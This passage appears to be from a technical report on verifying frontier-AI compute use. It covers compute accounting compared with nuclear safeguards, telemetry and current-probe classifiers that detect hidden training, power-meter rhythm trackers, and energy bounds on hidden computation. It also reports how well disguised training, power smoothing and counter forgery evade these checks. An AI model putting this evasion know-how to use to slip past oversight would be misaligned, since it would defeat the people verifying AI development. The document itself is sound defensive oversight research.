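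To discourage companies from doing capabilities research under the safety label, the AI Futures Project would make them publish the code and results of all safety work that counts towards the minimum, with limited exceptions. Competitors could then read the research of any company that used this compute to improve its models. Auditors would see the full records, including anything left unpublished. The group acknowledges that researchers may avoid using their best code in experiments they have to publish, and it would start with a minimum of about 5% while testing the arrangement. A lab could do something similar internally by letting all its researchers read the records of smaller experiments, since someone who knows the field may notice that an experiment described as a two-day ablation has been running for three weeks.

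The group worked out these tentative proposals in about a week. An internal safety authority may already have the access they describe, and can use it to identify the 50 largest small experiments and ask the owner of each what it was for.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have kept accounts of this kind for decades. For each area of a plant, they take the material present at the start of a period, add what came in, and subtract what went out and what they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for". It is rarely exactly zero, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes and equipment. Inspectors therefore compare it with the expected measurement error before drawing any conclusion.

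Nuclear material accounting has the same problem of scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a nuclear weapon. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, the error in the annual account is 80 kilograms, ten times that amount. Agencies therefore supplement the account with seals, cameras and inspections. They also divide plants into smaller accounting areas, much as an authority can balance each hall of a cluster separately.

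Compute resembles nuclear material in some of the ways that make accounting possible. Baker and colleagues find that, among the resources that go into AI, high-end chips are relatively specialised and physically large. Training data and algorithms are easy to copy and take up almost no space, so nobody could keep a comparable account of them. Chips are even easier to account for than plutonium in solution, because an inspector can count them exactly and each one provides exactly 720 chip-hours in a 30-day month.

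Unlike plutonium, chip-hours can't be inventoried after they have passed. Plutonium missing from an account still exists somewhere, and inspectors can return next month to measure what is left in the plant. The authority can recount the chips, but it can't measure last month's computing directly, so it depends on records made at the time.

Misdescription is also a bigger problem for compute than for nuclear material. An inspector can test a container of nuclear material to check its label, but can't tell whether a past chip-hour went to an experiment or an undeclared run unless someone kept readings, logs or checkpoints. The 8-kilogram figure has stayed fixed for decades, but the compute needed for a model of a given ability keeps falling, so an authority that accepts a remainder of 1.1 million chip-hours this year may have good reason to investigate the same remainder next year.

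## Telling training from other work with chip telemetry

A compute account can balance even if some of the 12 million chip-hours listed as inference went to training. The authority can check this with telemetry, which is data on how the chips are running, such as their power and memory use. These readings follow different patterns in training and inference. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases, can recognise those patterns without access to anyone's code, data or model.

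### Why training looks different

Inference uses only forward passes, which turn an input into predictions. Each training step adds a backward pass, which calculates how every weight should change, and an optimiser update, which makes the changes. Because of the backward pass, training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that nobody can remove this difference without giving up the training.

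The forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. The optimiser update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly before the next step. A long run repeats this cycle thousands of times at a fairly steady rhythm.

Training also needs more memory. The chip has to keep intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. For every weight being trained, it also has to store the calculated change and the optimiser's running statistics. Memory use therefore tends to climb early in the job and stay high. When many chips train one model, they exchange results at each step, so their activity rises and falls together. Scher and Thiergart note that inference servers can process separate batches independently, so they don't need these exchanges. During the training of Llama 3.1 405B, simultaneous changes across the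 chips moved the data centre's power draw by tens of megawatts.

Inference has two phases. In prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once, which uses the arithmetic units heavily. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time and spends much of the time waiting for memory. Prefill is easily mistaken for training because it is nearly the same computation as the forward pass in training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and 101 of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to use how readings change over time.

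### Classifying jobs from standard readings

Earlier classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, according to Ansari, but they were tested on clusters where nobody was trying to hide anything. Rahman and Tajdari included disguised training in their tests. They used nine readings available on NVIDIA's recent chips: two measures of how busy the chip is, memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data flowing into and out of the chip. Collecting these once a second does not measurably slow the job.

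The researchers ran 162 workloads 1,404 times on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as physics simulations and cryptocurrency mining. Nearly half of the training runs were disguised. The researchers split the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, including how much the power varied and how regularly it repeated. They classified the windows with a random forest, which combines the votes of several hundred decision trees. They kept each run entirely in either the training data or the test data so that the classifier couldn't rely on recognising individual runs.

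The classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and 3.06% of the others (its false-alarm rate). Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. When the researchers trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on ordinary work from the ninth, its accuracy was above 99%.

These results come from single servers with at most eight chips, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. The tests also left out inference servers that handle many users at once, as most of a lab's inference servers do. An authority would need to test the classifier on its own servers before trusting the 3.06% figure.

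### Measuring current at the board

A sensor attached to a chip's power supply can take readings far more often than the chip reports them, and it doesn't depend on the operator's software. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work at about 10 million samples per second, covering 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The optimiser update was the clearest sign of training. Nearly all the useful information was at low frequencies, and accuracy was still about 95% at 38,000 samples per second, so a much cheaper recorder might be enough.

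*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe and chip but trained a detector only on recordings of permitted work (idling, prefill and decode). The detector flags anything that looks different from those recordings, so it needs no examples of training. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it caught all 188 episodes of disguised training in the test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

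Nearly all of those 8.8 hours were idle time, though. Only about half an hour was decode and none was prefill, so the true rate during decode could be as high as six false alarms an hour. The model also had just 168 million parameters. An alarm from this detector means only that the chip's work was unlike anything on the permitted list, so it doesn't show that the chip was training. The alarm was on 99.8% of the time during unlisted non-AI work.

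Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. The one trained partly on disguised work flagged every window of ordinary prefill as training. The one trained only on ordinary work flagged 2.4% of prefill but completely missed one of the hidden runs. Kimpson's recording equipment and model were different from theirs, so the results don't rank the methods fairly, but they are good evidence that an error rate measured on one set-up may not hold on another.

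### How well detection held against disguise

Both teams that built classifiers also tried to defeat them. The table gives the share of disguised training that the classifiers detected. This share depended heavily on the examples used to train each classifier.

| Disguised examples used to train the classifier | Nine chip readings | Current probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–100% | 30–100% |
| Other disguises, but not the one tested | 43–100% | 48–100% |
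| The disguise tested | 100% | 86–100% |

Using the chip readings, the classifier detected an unfamiliar disguise 95.2% of the time on average when the evader had not seen the classifier. When the evader had studied an earlier version, it averaged 43% for one group of disguises and 87% for the other. It detected at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips. This is encouraging for an authority concerned with large runs, but nobody has tested the classifier beyond one server.

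The current probe detected three of the four disguises at least 99% of the time, even when they were unfamiliar. The fourth accounts for the 48% in the table. Adding a test for the optimiser update raised detection of that disguise to at least 98%. Gargiulo and Kulp tuned this test to add no false alarms on the tuning recordings, but it added some on others.

The four methods of disguise also cut training throughput by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary full fine-tuning of the same model. A 1e24 FLOP run that normally takes 700,000 chip-hours would then take between 970,000 and 2.3 million, so whoever hid it would have more chip-hours to explain in the compute account.

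### Five training jobs among 10,000

Suppose that 10,000 jobs on the example cluster are labeled "inference" in one month, and five of them are actually training. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates applied to whole jobs, the classifier would flag about five training jobs (0.989 × 5) and about 306 inference jobs (0.0306 × 9,995), so about one flagged job in 63 would be training.

In general, if b is the share of jobs that are training, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

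b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In this example, only 1.6% of flagged windows are training. In the researchers' own tests, the share was 97%, because training made up more than half of the test material. If each check took an hour, the 306 false alarms would keep nearly two people busy full time. A lower false-alarm rate would help a great deal, as the next table shows. The table keeps recall at 98.9%, although a stricter setting would normally miss more training.

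| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 306 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 100 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 33% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 83% |

The published rate applies to 30-second windows, and a one-hour job contains 120 of them. If errors were independent, an innocent one-hour job would have a 98% chance of at least one flagged window. The authority could avoid most of these alarms by flagging a job only when most of its windows look like training. But errors within a job are probably correlated. A job that is mostly prefill might look like training from start to finish, and no voting rule would correct that. The authority should therefore measure the false-alarm rate per job, using jobs it knows are inference.

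The authority can also start with the largest jobs, but it should first link jobs that belong to the same run. A run of 1e23 FLOP takes about 70,000 chip-hours, so the 12 million chip-hours of inference could include at most 171 jobs of that size. At a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, those jobs would produce about five false alarms.

### Most of a lab's work is supposed to be training

Even a classifier that detected training perfectly would reveal little about most of the cluster. In the example month, declared runs and smaller experiments used 52 million of the 72 million chip-hours, and most of those jobs trained models with the lab's knowledge. If the classifier flags a small experiment as training, the authority learns nothing new, because it needs to know whether the run was large enough to declare, which model it started from, and whether it is in the register.

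Telemetry is most useful on machines where nobody should be training, such as those reserved for inference or evaluation and those listed as idle or broken. A lab can strengthen the check by setting up a pool of machines on which its rules forbid training. Any confirmed training there would be a discrepancy, whatever its size. Kimpson's method also suits such a pool because the list of permitted work is short.

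### Reinforcement learning

Most of the chips in a reinforcement learning job may be running inference, as they were for Beam. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from AllenAI, describes using 20 servers to generate attempts and eight to update the weights of the larger reasoning model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) describes the generating side as functionally identical to large-scale inference. The generating chips drew about 600 watts each, while the training chips drew only 130 to 220 watts because they spent about 75% of their time waiting for attempts. A detection rule that assumed training draws more power than inference would have mislabelled both groups.

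In reinforcement learning, the share of time spent generating attempts varies with the task and the length of the answers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49% to 58% in one set-up. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% to 91% for answers of up to 16,000 tokens, and over 95% when the limit was 32,000 or more. An authority that averaged readings over all the chips in such a job would probably misclassify it as inference, so it should classify each group of chips separately and treat the whole job as training if any group is updating weights.

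Some labs also spread this work onto machines that serve customers. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates attempts on serving chips while they keep answering customers. In a test with a production trace, the serving chips averaged only 19% compute utilisation, so the potential savings are large. *PEARL* (2026) reports that the developers Kimi and Prime Intellect expand such work onto idle machines. A classifier applied to these machines would correctly detect inference, but the authority could still miss that they were part of a training run. *CTRL* (2026) keeps both training and generation on every chip, so one chip can legitimately show both patterns.

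Frequent weight changes on inference machines can help identify training. In one of the main Olmo 3 runs, a training step took about 1,000 seconds, so new weights were ready roughly every 17 minutes. A server that only answers customers doesn't need new weights that often. The authority could ask for a log of every weight change on the inference machines and match frequent changes to a run in the register.

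### Small fine-tuning jobs

Many small fine-tuning jobs use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. For a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and columns, a typical adapter might have 16 × (8,192 + 8,192) weights, or 0.4% as many as the matrix. The optimiser then has much less to update and store, which weakens two of the clearest signs of training. Small fine-tuning can still be detected when it has a chip to itself. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier detected 94% to 100% of ordinary training, and their recordings of ordinary training included LoRA jobs.

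Short jobs and idle chips make training harder to recognise. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, found that small jobs were the most numerous and spent most of their time at low utilisation. Telemetry from such jobs may contain long stretches with no training pattern.

Fine-tuning can also share a chip with inference for ordinary business reasons. In *DeltaServe*, Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built to run LoRA fine-tuning in the spare capacity of inference servers. In the company data they used, customers left about 40% of the inference capacity unused. The same share of the example cluster's inference would be 4.8 million chip-hours, enough for about 7e24 FLOP of training. A lab that uses such a system should enter it in the register and log its fine-tuning separately, because the machines labeled "inference" also do training.

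### Protecting the readings

Results from chip readings are reliable only if the readings are genuine, which current chips cannot guarantee. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) notes that even the H100 has no tamper-evident record of its use, and someone with administrator control of the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that a trustworthy system would need. The monitoring program must read the counters through a path that administrators cannot alter. The readings must be signed with a key built into the hardware, with safeguards against replaying old readings. The system must also check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring program or its classifier. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) points out that the tamper-resistant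 read paths and verified monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

An internal authority can still make falsification harder by collecting the chip readings itself, as it does the job records. It should keep the classifier's details from the teams it monitors, since evaders who had studied one version reduced its detection rate to as low as 6%. It can also check the chip readings against those from an outside instrument, as Rahman and Tajdari did with a plug-in power meter on a desktop computer. During ordinary work, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each 1-watt rise in the chip's reported power. The rest of the computer used 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs but 180 to 230 watts during some disguised jobs, a difference that the chip's readings did not show.

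For Kimpson's method, the authority must also protect the recordings of permitted work. If training takes place during recording, the detector may later miss training without raising unusual alarms. The authority should therefore supervise the recording. It should also spread the recordings over several days, because those from a single session led to alarms on 29% of ordinary decode from other days. Finally, it should periodically run known training jobs to confirm that the detector flags them. One faulty version flagged only 0.17% of plain training, so a single test would have exposed it. Other faults affected only training that was harder to recognise, so the tests need to include some training of that kind.

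Probes that measure electrical current avoid the problem of forged counters, and the authority does not need one on every chip. The example cluster's inference uses the equivalent of 16,667 chips. If a hidden run used 1,000 of them all month, probes on 49 randomly chosen chips would have a 95% chance of covering at least one chip in the run. The staff who assign jobs should not know which chips have probes. At Kimpson's rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 49 probes would raise about 4,000 false alarms a month, so the authority would have to ignore brief alarms and look for those that last many minutes or appear on several chips together. A meter on the building's supply would not require equipment on individual chips. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests that approach in simulation.

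## What power meters can and cannot show

A meter on a building's electricity supply can give the authority evidence of whether training is happening and, separately, of how much computation ran. Like a current probe on a chip, the meter does not depend on the operator's software, and one meter can cover thousands of chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues found that a fairly ordinary meter can detect a large training run by the rhythm of its power draw, at least in simulation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues found that readings from the same kind of meter put only a weak upper limit on how much computation an operator could have hidden.

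### The rhythm of synchronised training

Chips that train one model together draw much less power while they exchange results than while they compute. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) reports readings from a large production job on racks of H100s. Most of the fluctuation in power was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, or hertz (Hz).

Because the chips switch together, their power swings add up. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives an illustrative swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 H100s, the size of the example cluster, assuming every chip drops from 700 watts to 100 watts at each exchange. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, model a drop of only about 30%, which would make the swing about 23 megawatts.

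Rhythms like this are visible on the grid. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) describes a year of fast measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion. They contained a 0.40 Hz cycle that came from data-centre workloads, though engineers first mistook it for a fault in the power system.

Inference normally has no shared rhythm. Servers add and drop requests at every step, so the fluctuations in their power spread over many frequencies.

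### Following a rhythm that drifts

The simplest way to find a rhythm is to measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency and look for a sharp peak. This works only if the rhythm stays constant. Each step of a real training run finishes only when the slowest chip does, so one overheating chip or congested network link can slow the whole run by tens of percent, for anything from seconds to hours. Such changes in speed during a five-minute recording spread the peak across many frequencies.

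Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a tracker, a method that engineers developed for sonar and astronomers later adopted to search for gravitational waves. It has four steps:

1. Cut the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure the strength of the fluctuation at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Divide each strength by the median for that frame and take the natural logarithm. Call the result L.
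4. Find the path through the frames, one frequency per frame, that has the highest score.

The score of a path is

V = (sum of L along the path − total number of frequency steps moved) / 36

where one frequency step is 0.0625 Hz. Moving one step costs as much as a 2.7-fold drop in strength. A path can therefore follow a strong rhythm as it drifts, but it gains little by jumping between random peaks. The tracker reports training if V is above a threshold, which the researchers set so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run would exceed it.

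In a test on 200 simulated training recordings at each of six levels of frequency drift, the tracker detected every recording with up to 0.4 Hz of drift and 96% of those with 1.5 Hz, the highest level. The better of two fixed-frequency tests detected 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% at 0.4 Hz of drift.

### What kind of meter is fast enough

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 33% with one reading a second. It was 32% with 20 readings a second when each was averaged over a full second, because each average then covered one complete cycle and was nearly the same wherever the cycle started.

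Some meters also filter out any fluctuation too fast for their reading rate. If the filter is sharp, the authority would need about 3.4 readings a second to preserve rhythms of up to 1.7 Hz. Ten readings a second would leave a comfortable margin.

The lab's electricity bills won't help, because Choukse and colleagues note that utilities compare planned and actual power over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes. The fast recorders that utilities use to study grid disturbances commonly report 30 or 60 times a second, according to Cheerla. If one is installed at the site's grid connection, the authority could ask the utility for its data.

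A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording is too high for continuous use. Each meter would make 8,640 recordings in 30 days and raise about 86 false alarms. The authority needs to combine many recordings before it acts.

### How well detection held against disguised runs

Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight ways of disguising a training run, at 46 settings in all. At 43 of those settings, the tracker still detected training in at least 95% of recordings. The strongest disguise they found, which they tested separately, hid training in 73% of five-minute recordings.

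That disguise worked much less well over longer periods. The researchers converted each recording's score into a factor that was larger when the recording looked more like training, and kept a running product of these factors through the day. The test raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000. It caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It raised a false alarm on three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. But for nearly all of the runs that escaped, the product was not growing on average, so running the test longer would probably not have caught them.

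In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the disguise also increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%, or by 81% with better tuning. With a 93% increase, a run of 1e24 FLOP would take about 1.35 million chip-hours on the example cluster. The increase could be quite different for a large model.

### Why these results may not carry over to a real cluster

All the power recordings in these tests were simulated. The training part uses Ko and Zhu's model, which they based on published measurements but could not check in detail because data from whole facilities are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part and have not compared it with measured power. The detection and false-alarm rates therefore describe simulated data centres, and nobody knows how close the rates at a real one would be.

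An internal authority could test how well power meters detect training in the same way as it would test a chip-level detector. It would set the threshold using recordings made under supervision while no training was running, then run known training jobs and check whether they are detected.

The simulated test is also easier than the authority's usual problem. One large workload, either training or inference, accounted for 90% of the peak power. In both cases, four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs shared the other 10%, so the threshold allowed for small training runs in the background. The test can detect one dominant training run where the operator declared inference, but not a small extra run among permitted ones.

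A meter on the whole example cluster would reveal very little, because most of the chips are doing permitted training. Power draw from an undeclared run on 1,000 chips would swing by at most 0.67 megawatts, while power draw from a declared run on 50,000 chips could swing by 33 megawatts. Even if the tracker found two rhythms in the power readings, the authority would not know which jobs they came from.

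Like chip telemetry, meters are more useful on a pool where the lab forbids training, such as the 16,667 chips reserved for inference in the example cluster. A hidden run on 1,000 of them would take up about 6% of the pool, still far below the 90% in the simulation. If the authority divided the pool among 15 meters, each would cover about 1,100 chips, and a run that filled one group would dominate that group's readings. A run spread over several groups would account for a smaller share of each meter's reading. The authority could then look for the same rhythm at the same time on several meters, though nobody has tested how well this works.

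### Training without this rhythm, and this rhythm without training

The tracker covers only training steps that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. Choukse and colleagues report that the power draw of large jobs may take tens of seconds to complete a cycle. The authority can search for slower rhythms by using longer frames, but it would have to measure the detection rate again. Reinforcement learning can be slower still. The tracker would not detect the 17-minute rhythm of Olmo 3's training steps, although shorter cycles within a step might be detectable.

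Other workloads can have the same power rhythm as training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with a regular cycle, including a steady pulse of inference requests and an oscillating power controller. They tested three classifiers that had perfectly separated training from ordinary inference, and each labelled at least 97% of these recordings as training. On a real A100, the chip's own power management produced a rhythm of 0.31 to 0.45 Hz whenever the load varied. Large batches of evaluations may also repeat regularly.

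An alarm is therefore evidence of a regular schedule, but it does not prove training. The authority can check whether the rhythm started and stopped with a recorded job, then read that job's code. It can also list the known rhythms of the building's equipment, as gravitational-wave astronomers do for their detectors. It should not dismiss every alarm at a listed frequency, though, because a training run could have the same rhythm by chance or by design.

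### Why energy does not give a count of operations

The authority cannot calculate exactly how much computation ran by dividing the month's energy by a fixed energy per operation, because the energy per operation varies. Chips use energy mainly by switching transistors, and the work affects how many transistors switch and at what voltage. The table shows how much each cause changed the energy per operation when Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100.

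| Cause | Highest energy divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit to 8-bit | 13.5 |
| The values that the chip multiplies | 1.9 |
| Where on the chip or in memory the data are | 1.04 |
| Supply voltage, which rises with clock speed | About 1.5 (assumed, not measured) |

An operation takes more energy when it uses longer numbers, which need more circuitry, when its values flip more bits from the previous operation, or when its data comes from more distant memory. Energy per operation also rises with the square of the voltage. Raising the clock speed alone doesn't change it, because the chip draws more power but performs proportionally more operations.

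The measured energy ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. The same electricity could therefore have powered about 25 times as many operations in the most efficient case as in the least efficient.

### Deriving a limit on hidden computation

A power meter can't count the computations a cluster performs, but its readings can set an upper limit on undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues ask how much extra computation could run without making the energy use look too high. They assume that the meter is perfect and that the authority has confirmed by other means that the declared work ran.

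| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | Operations the machine could perform over the period at its peak rate, in the declared number format |
| h | Declared operations as a share of M |
| r_max, r_min | Highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation |
| q | Lowest plausible energy per hidden operation |
| ΔE | Highest minus lowest plausible overhead energy, such as leakage and idle power |
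| γ | Peak rate in the hidden work's number format, divided by the peak rate in the declared format |

Honest work could use as much as r_max per operation, plus the highest overhead, so the authority has to accept any total up to that amount. If the declared work really used r_min per operation and the overhead was at its lowest, the energy left over would be

(r_max − r_min) × h × M + ΔE

Dividing by q gives the largest number of hidden operations this energy could pay for. Dividing again by M turns that number into a share of the machine's capacity:

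energy limit = h × (r_max − r_min) / q + ΔE / (q × M)

Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. That gives a second limit:

capacity limit = (1 − h) × γ

The bound on hidden computation, β, is the smaller of the energy limit and the capacity limit. More declared work raises the energy limit, because the authority is unsure about the energy used by more operations, and lowers the capacity limit, because less of the machine is free.

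For declared work in 16-bit format on an A100, r_min was 1.10 picojoules per operation and r_max was 2.19. The least energy-intensive hidden operations, in 8-bit format, used 0.51 picojoules each. Overhead varied by 41.2 watts, and the chip's peak is 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. With these values, the energy limit is 2.14h + 0.26. The A100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so γ is 2 and the capacity limit is 2 × (1 − h). Both limits equal 1.16 when h is 0.42.

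In the worst case, the meter cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could have done in the declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden operations may use a faster format.

The figure of 1.16 is cautious, since one workload may not be able to reach all the extremes at once. To see how much was possible, the researchers built a workload that stayed within the energy allowance while doing hidden work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

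### How extra information lowers the bound

The bound falls if the authority has information beyond the meter reading. Each row of the next table also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. The last column applies the A100 results to the example cluster, which could perform about 2.6e26 operations in a month if every H100 ran at its peak 16-bit rate throughout.

| Added condition | Bound, as a share of capacity | Illustration for the example cluster (operations a month) |
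|---|---|---|
| The declared work ran in its declared 16-bit format | 1.16 | 3.0e26 |
| The authority re-runs the declared work to measure its energy, and knows the original clock speed and where the data were | 0.34 | 8.7e25 |
| Each hidden operation uses at least as much energy as in two measured language-model workloads | 0.071 | 1.8e25 |
| The chip's overhead is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 | 1.5e25 |

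The last column is only an illustration. The measurements come from single A100s, and H100s may use energy differently. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the bound to a whole facility, because the operator can choose how to divide the work among its chips.

Even with every restriction in place, the remaining 1.5e25 FLOP is 15 times the size at which the example lab's rules require full review of a run. With re-execution alone, the bound is close to the 1e26 FLOP that the whole cluster delivers in a normal month.

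The conditions are also hard to meet. The bound of 0.34 assumes that the authority's test machines match the lab's to within 0.05 picojoules per operation. Other A100s of the same model agreed to within 2% to 3%, but the researchers did not compare different kinds of hardware. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, the bound would be about 0.54. If the authority did not know the clock speed, the bound would be about 1, so re-execution would have achieved almost nothing. An internal authority can read clock speeds from the chips' telemetry, but then its result again depends on the operator's machines, which the meter was supposed to avoid.

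The energy floor in the third row depends on an assumption about what kind of work someone would want to hide. The researchers measured two versions of a language-model block running on real text and found that each operation used at least 2.53 picojoules. Other useful work might use less. If the authority instead assumed that the hidden work used a 16-bit format, the bound would be 0.66 without re-execution and 0.23 with it. That assumption is weaker for H100s, which can also train in an 8-bit floating-point format.

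About 70% of the final bound of 0.059 comes from uncertainty about overhead. If the authority could measure each chip's overhead directly, the bound would fall to 0.030, or about 7.7e24 operations a month on the example cluster.

### Cooling and conversion losses

The A100 figures come from the chip's own energy counter. A meter farther from the chip also measures energy used by other equipment. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts the losses at 2–3% in the site's wiring and transformers, 2–4% in the backup power supply, 4–6% in the rack's power supplies and 8–12% in the regulators next to the chips. After these losses, 77–85% of the incoming energy reaches the chips, not counting the energy used for cooling.

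Operators usually describe overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the facility's total energy divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, cooling and other overhead take 9% to 17% of the total. If the example cluster's computing equipment draws 100 megawatts, or 1 kilowatt per chip including a share of the server, the building draws between 110 and 120 megawatts. An authority that knew only that range would be unsure about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 chips, while a hidden run on 1,000 chips would use 1 megawatt.

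Separate meters on the cooling equipment would remove much of this uncertainty. An annual PUE figure is a poor substitute, because the overhead varies from hour to hour with the weather and the load.

Cooling matters much less when the authority is looking for a training rhythm. The power used for cooling mostly changes slowly, and the tracker compares frequencies within each 16-second frame, so a gradual rise has little effect on the score.

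Energy readings can still settle some simple disputes. In the example month, the operator listed 200 servers as broken. Their 1,600 chips alone would draw 1.1 megawatts at full power. A meter on those racks could easily distinguish that load from switched-off machines, without any estimate of operations.

### Where to put the meters

The authority should own the meters, seal them and collect the readings on its own computer. It can clamp a sensor around a supply cable without changing the servers. The best place for the sensor depends on what the authority wants to check.

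| Position | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Checking the site's total energy | Combines all jobs with cooling, and misses power generated on site |
| Supply to a hall or row | Looking for training in an inference pool | Batteries inside the racks may smooth the rhythm |
| Supply to a rack | Finding which machines have a rhythm, or are on when listed as off | The example cluster has 3,125 racks |
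| Battery or other energy store | Detecting a rhythm that the store absorbs | Measures only the power going in and out of the store |

If the authority has only a grid meter, it could also mistake running servers for idle ones when a site switches to backup power. Cheerla notes that this switch and a drop in work can look the same at the grid connection. In July 2026, data centres in Virginia moved about 3,800 megawatts to backup supplies after a single fault on a power line. A meter between the backup supply and the servers would prevent this mistake.

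### Batteries and power smoothing

Labs have good reasons to smooth their power draw, since large, regular swings can damage generators and destabilise the grid, and some utilities limit them for that reason. According to Cheerla, Southern Company, a US utility, allows a facility periodic swings of no more than 10 megawatts between 0.1 and 5 Hz. A single job on the whole example cluster could exceed that. Smoothing equipment is therefore no sign that a lab is hiding anything, but it can still hide the regular power swings of a training run.

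Moderate smoothing of a cluster's power draw may do little to hide a training run. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power supply that removed half of the power swing around one frequency, detection fell by at most two percentage points. When it removed 90% to 100% of the swing at 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, detection fell to between 45% and 63%. They did not model a battery large enough to flatten the load completely. Such a battery could hide the training rhythm from a meter on the grid side.

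The authority can deal with batteries by placing a second meter between the battery and the chips, where the swing is still present. It can also meter the battery itself, which has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm it cancels. This is easy when one large battery serves a hall, but Choukse and colleagues recommend storage inside each rack, in which case the meter has to go inside the rack too.

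Moving the meter does not help with smoothing that changes how much power the chips themselves draw. Some newer chips can hold their power above a set minimum, and some operators run extra calculations when training pauses. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a software system of this kind, which the company adopted because it was quick to deploy on existing machines. NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks that combine energy storage with deliberate extra power use by the chips. The authority would need to test its tracker with each system switched on. If an operator has turned on such smoothing in a pool reserved for inference, the authority should also ask why, because large synchronised power swings are much less common there.

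This type of smoothing also affects the energy account. In a simulation based on a real training job, Choukse and colleagues found that holding chips at or above 90% of their rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. On a building meter, that extra energy looks the same as extra computation. The operator should therefore log when smoothing is active, its settings, and its expected energy use.

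## Checking what a labelled job really did

Chip readings and power meters can show that a job trained a model, but not which model, on what data, or why. In the example month, the compute account lists 28 million chip-hours as smaller experiments, inference, or evaluation and safety work. To check these labels, the authority has to open individual jobs and compare each description with what the job left behind. Some labels may be false, and others will be out of date because a researcher who copies last month's script often copies its description too.

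### Reviewing one job

Before looking at the evidence, the reviewer should write down what a job with the stated purpose ought to need and produce. Otherwise the reviewer can easily find an innocent reason for each oddity as it comes up.

| Evidence | What to compare with the stated purpose | Mismatch in a job labelled "evaluation" |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The version that ran, not the latest one | It calculates how to change the weights |
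| Configuration | Number of chips, length, training settings | It sets a learning rate, which controls the size of weight changes |
| Data | Files the job read, and their size | It read far more text than the test contains |
| Starting checkpoint | Fingerprint of the file it loaded | It loaded a different model from the one under test |
| Outputs | Everything it wrote to storage | It saved new weights |
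| Later use | Jobs that read its outputs | A training run started from them |

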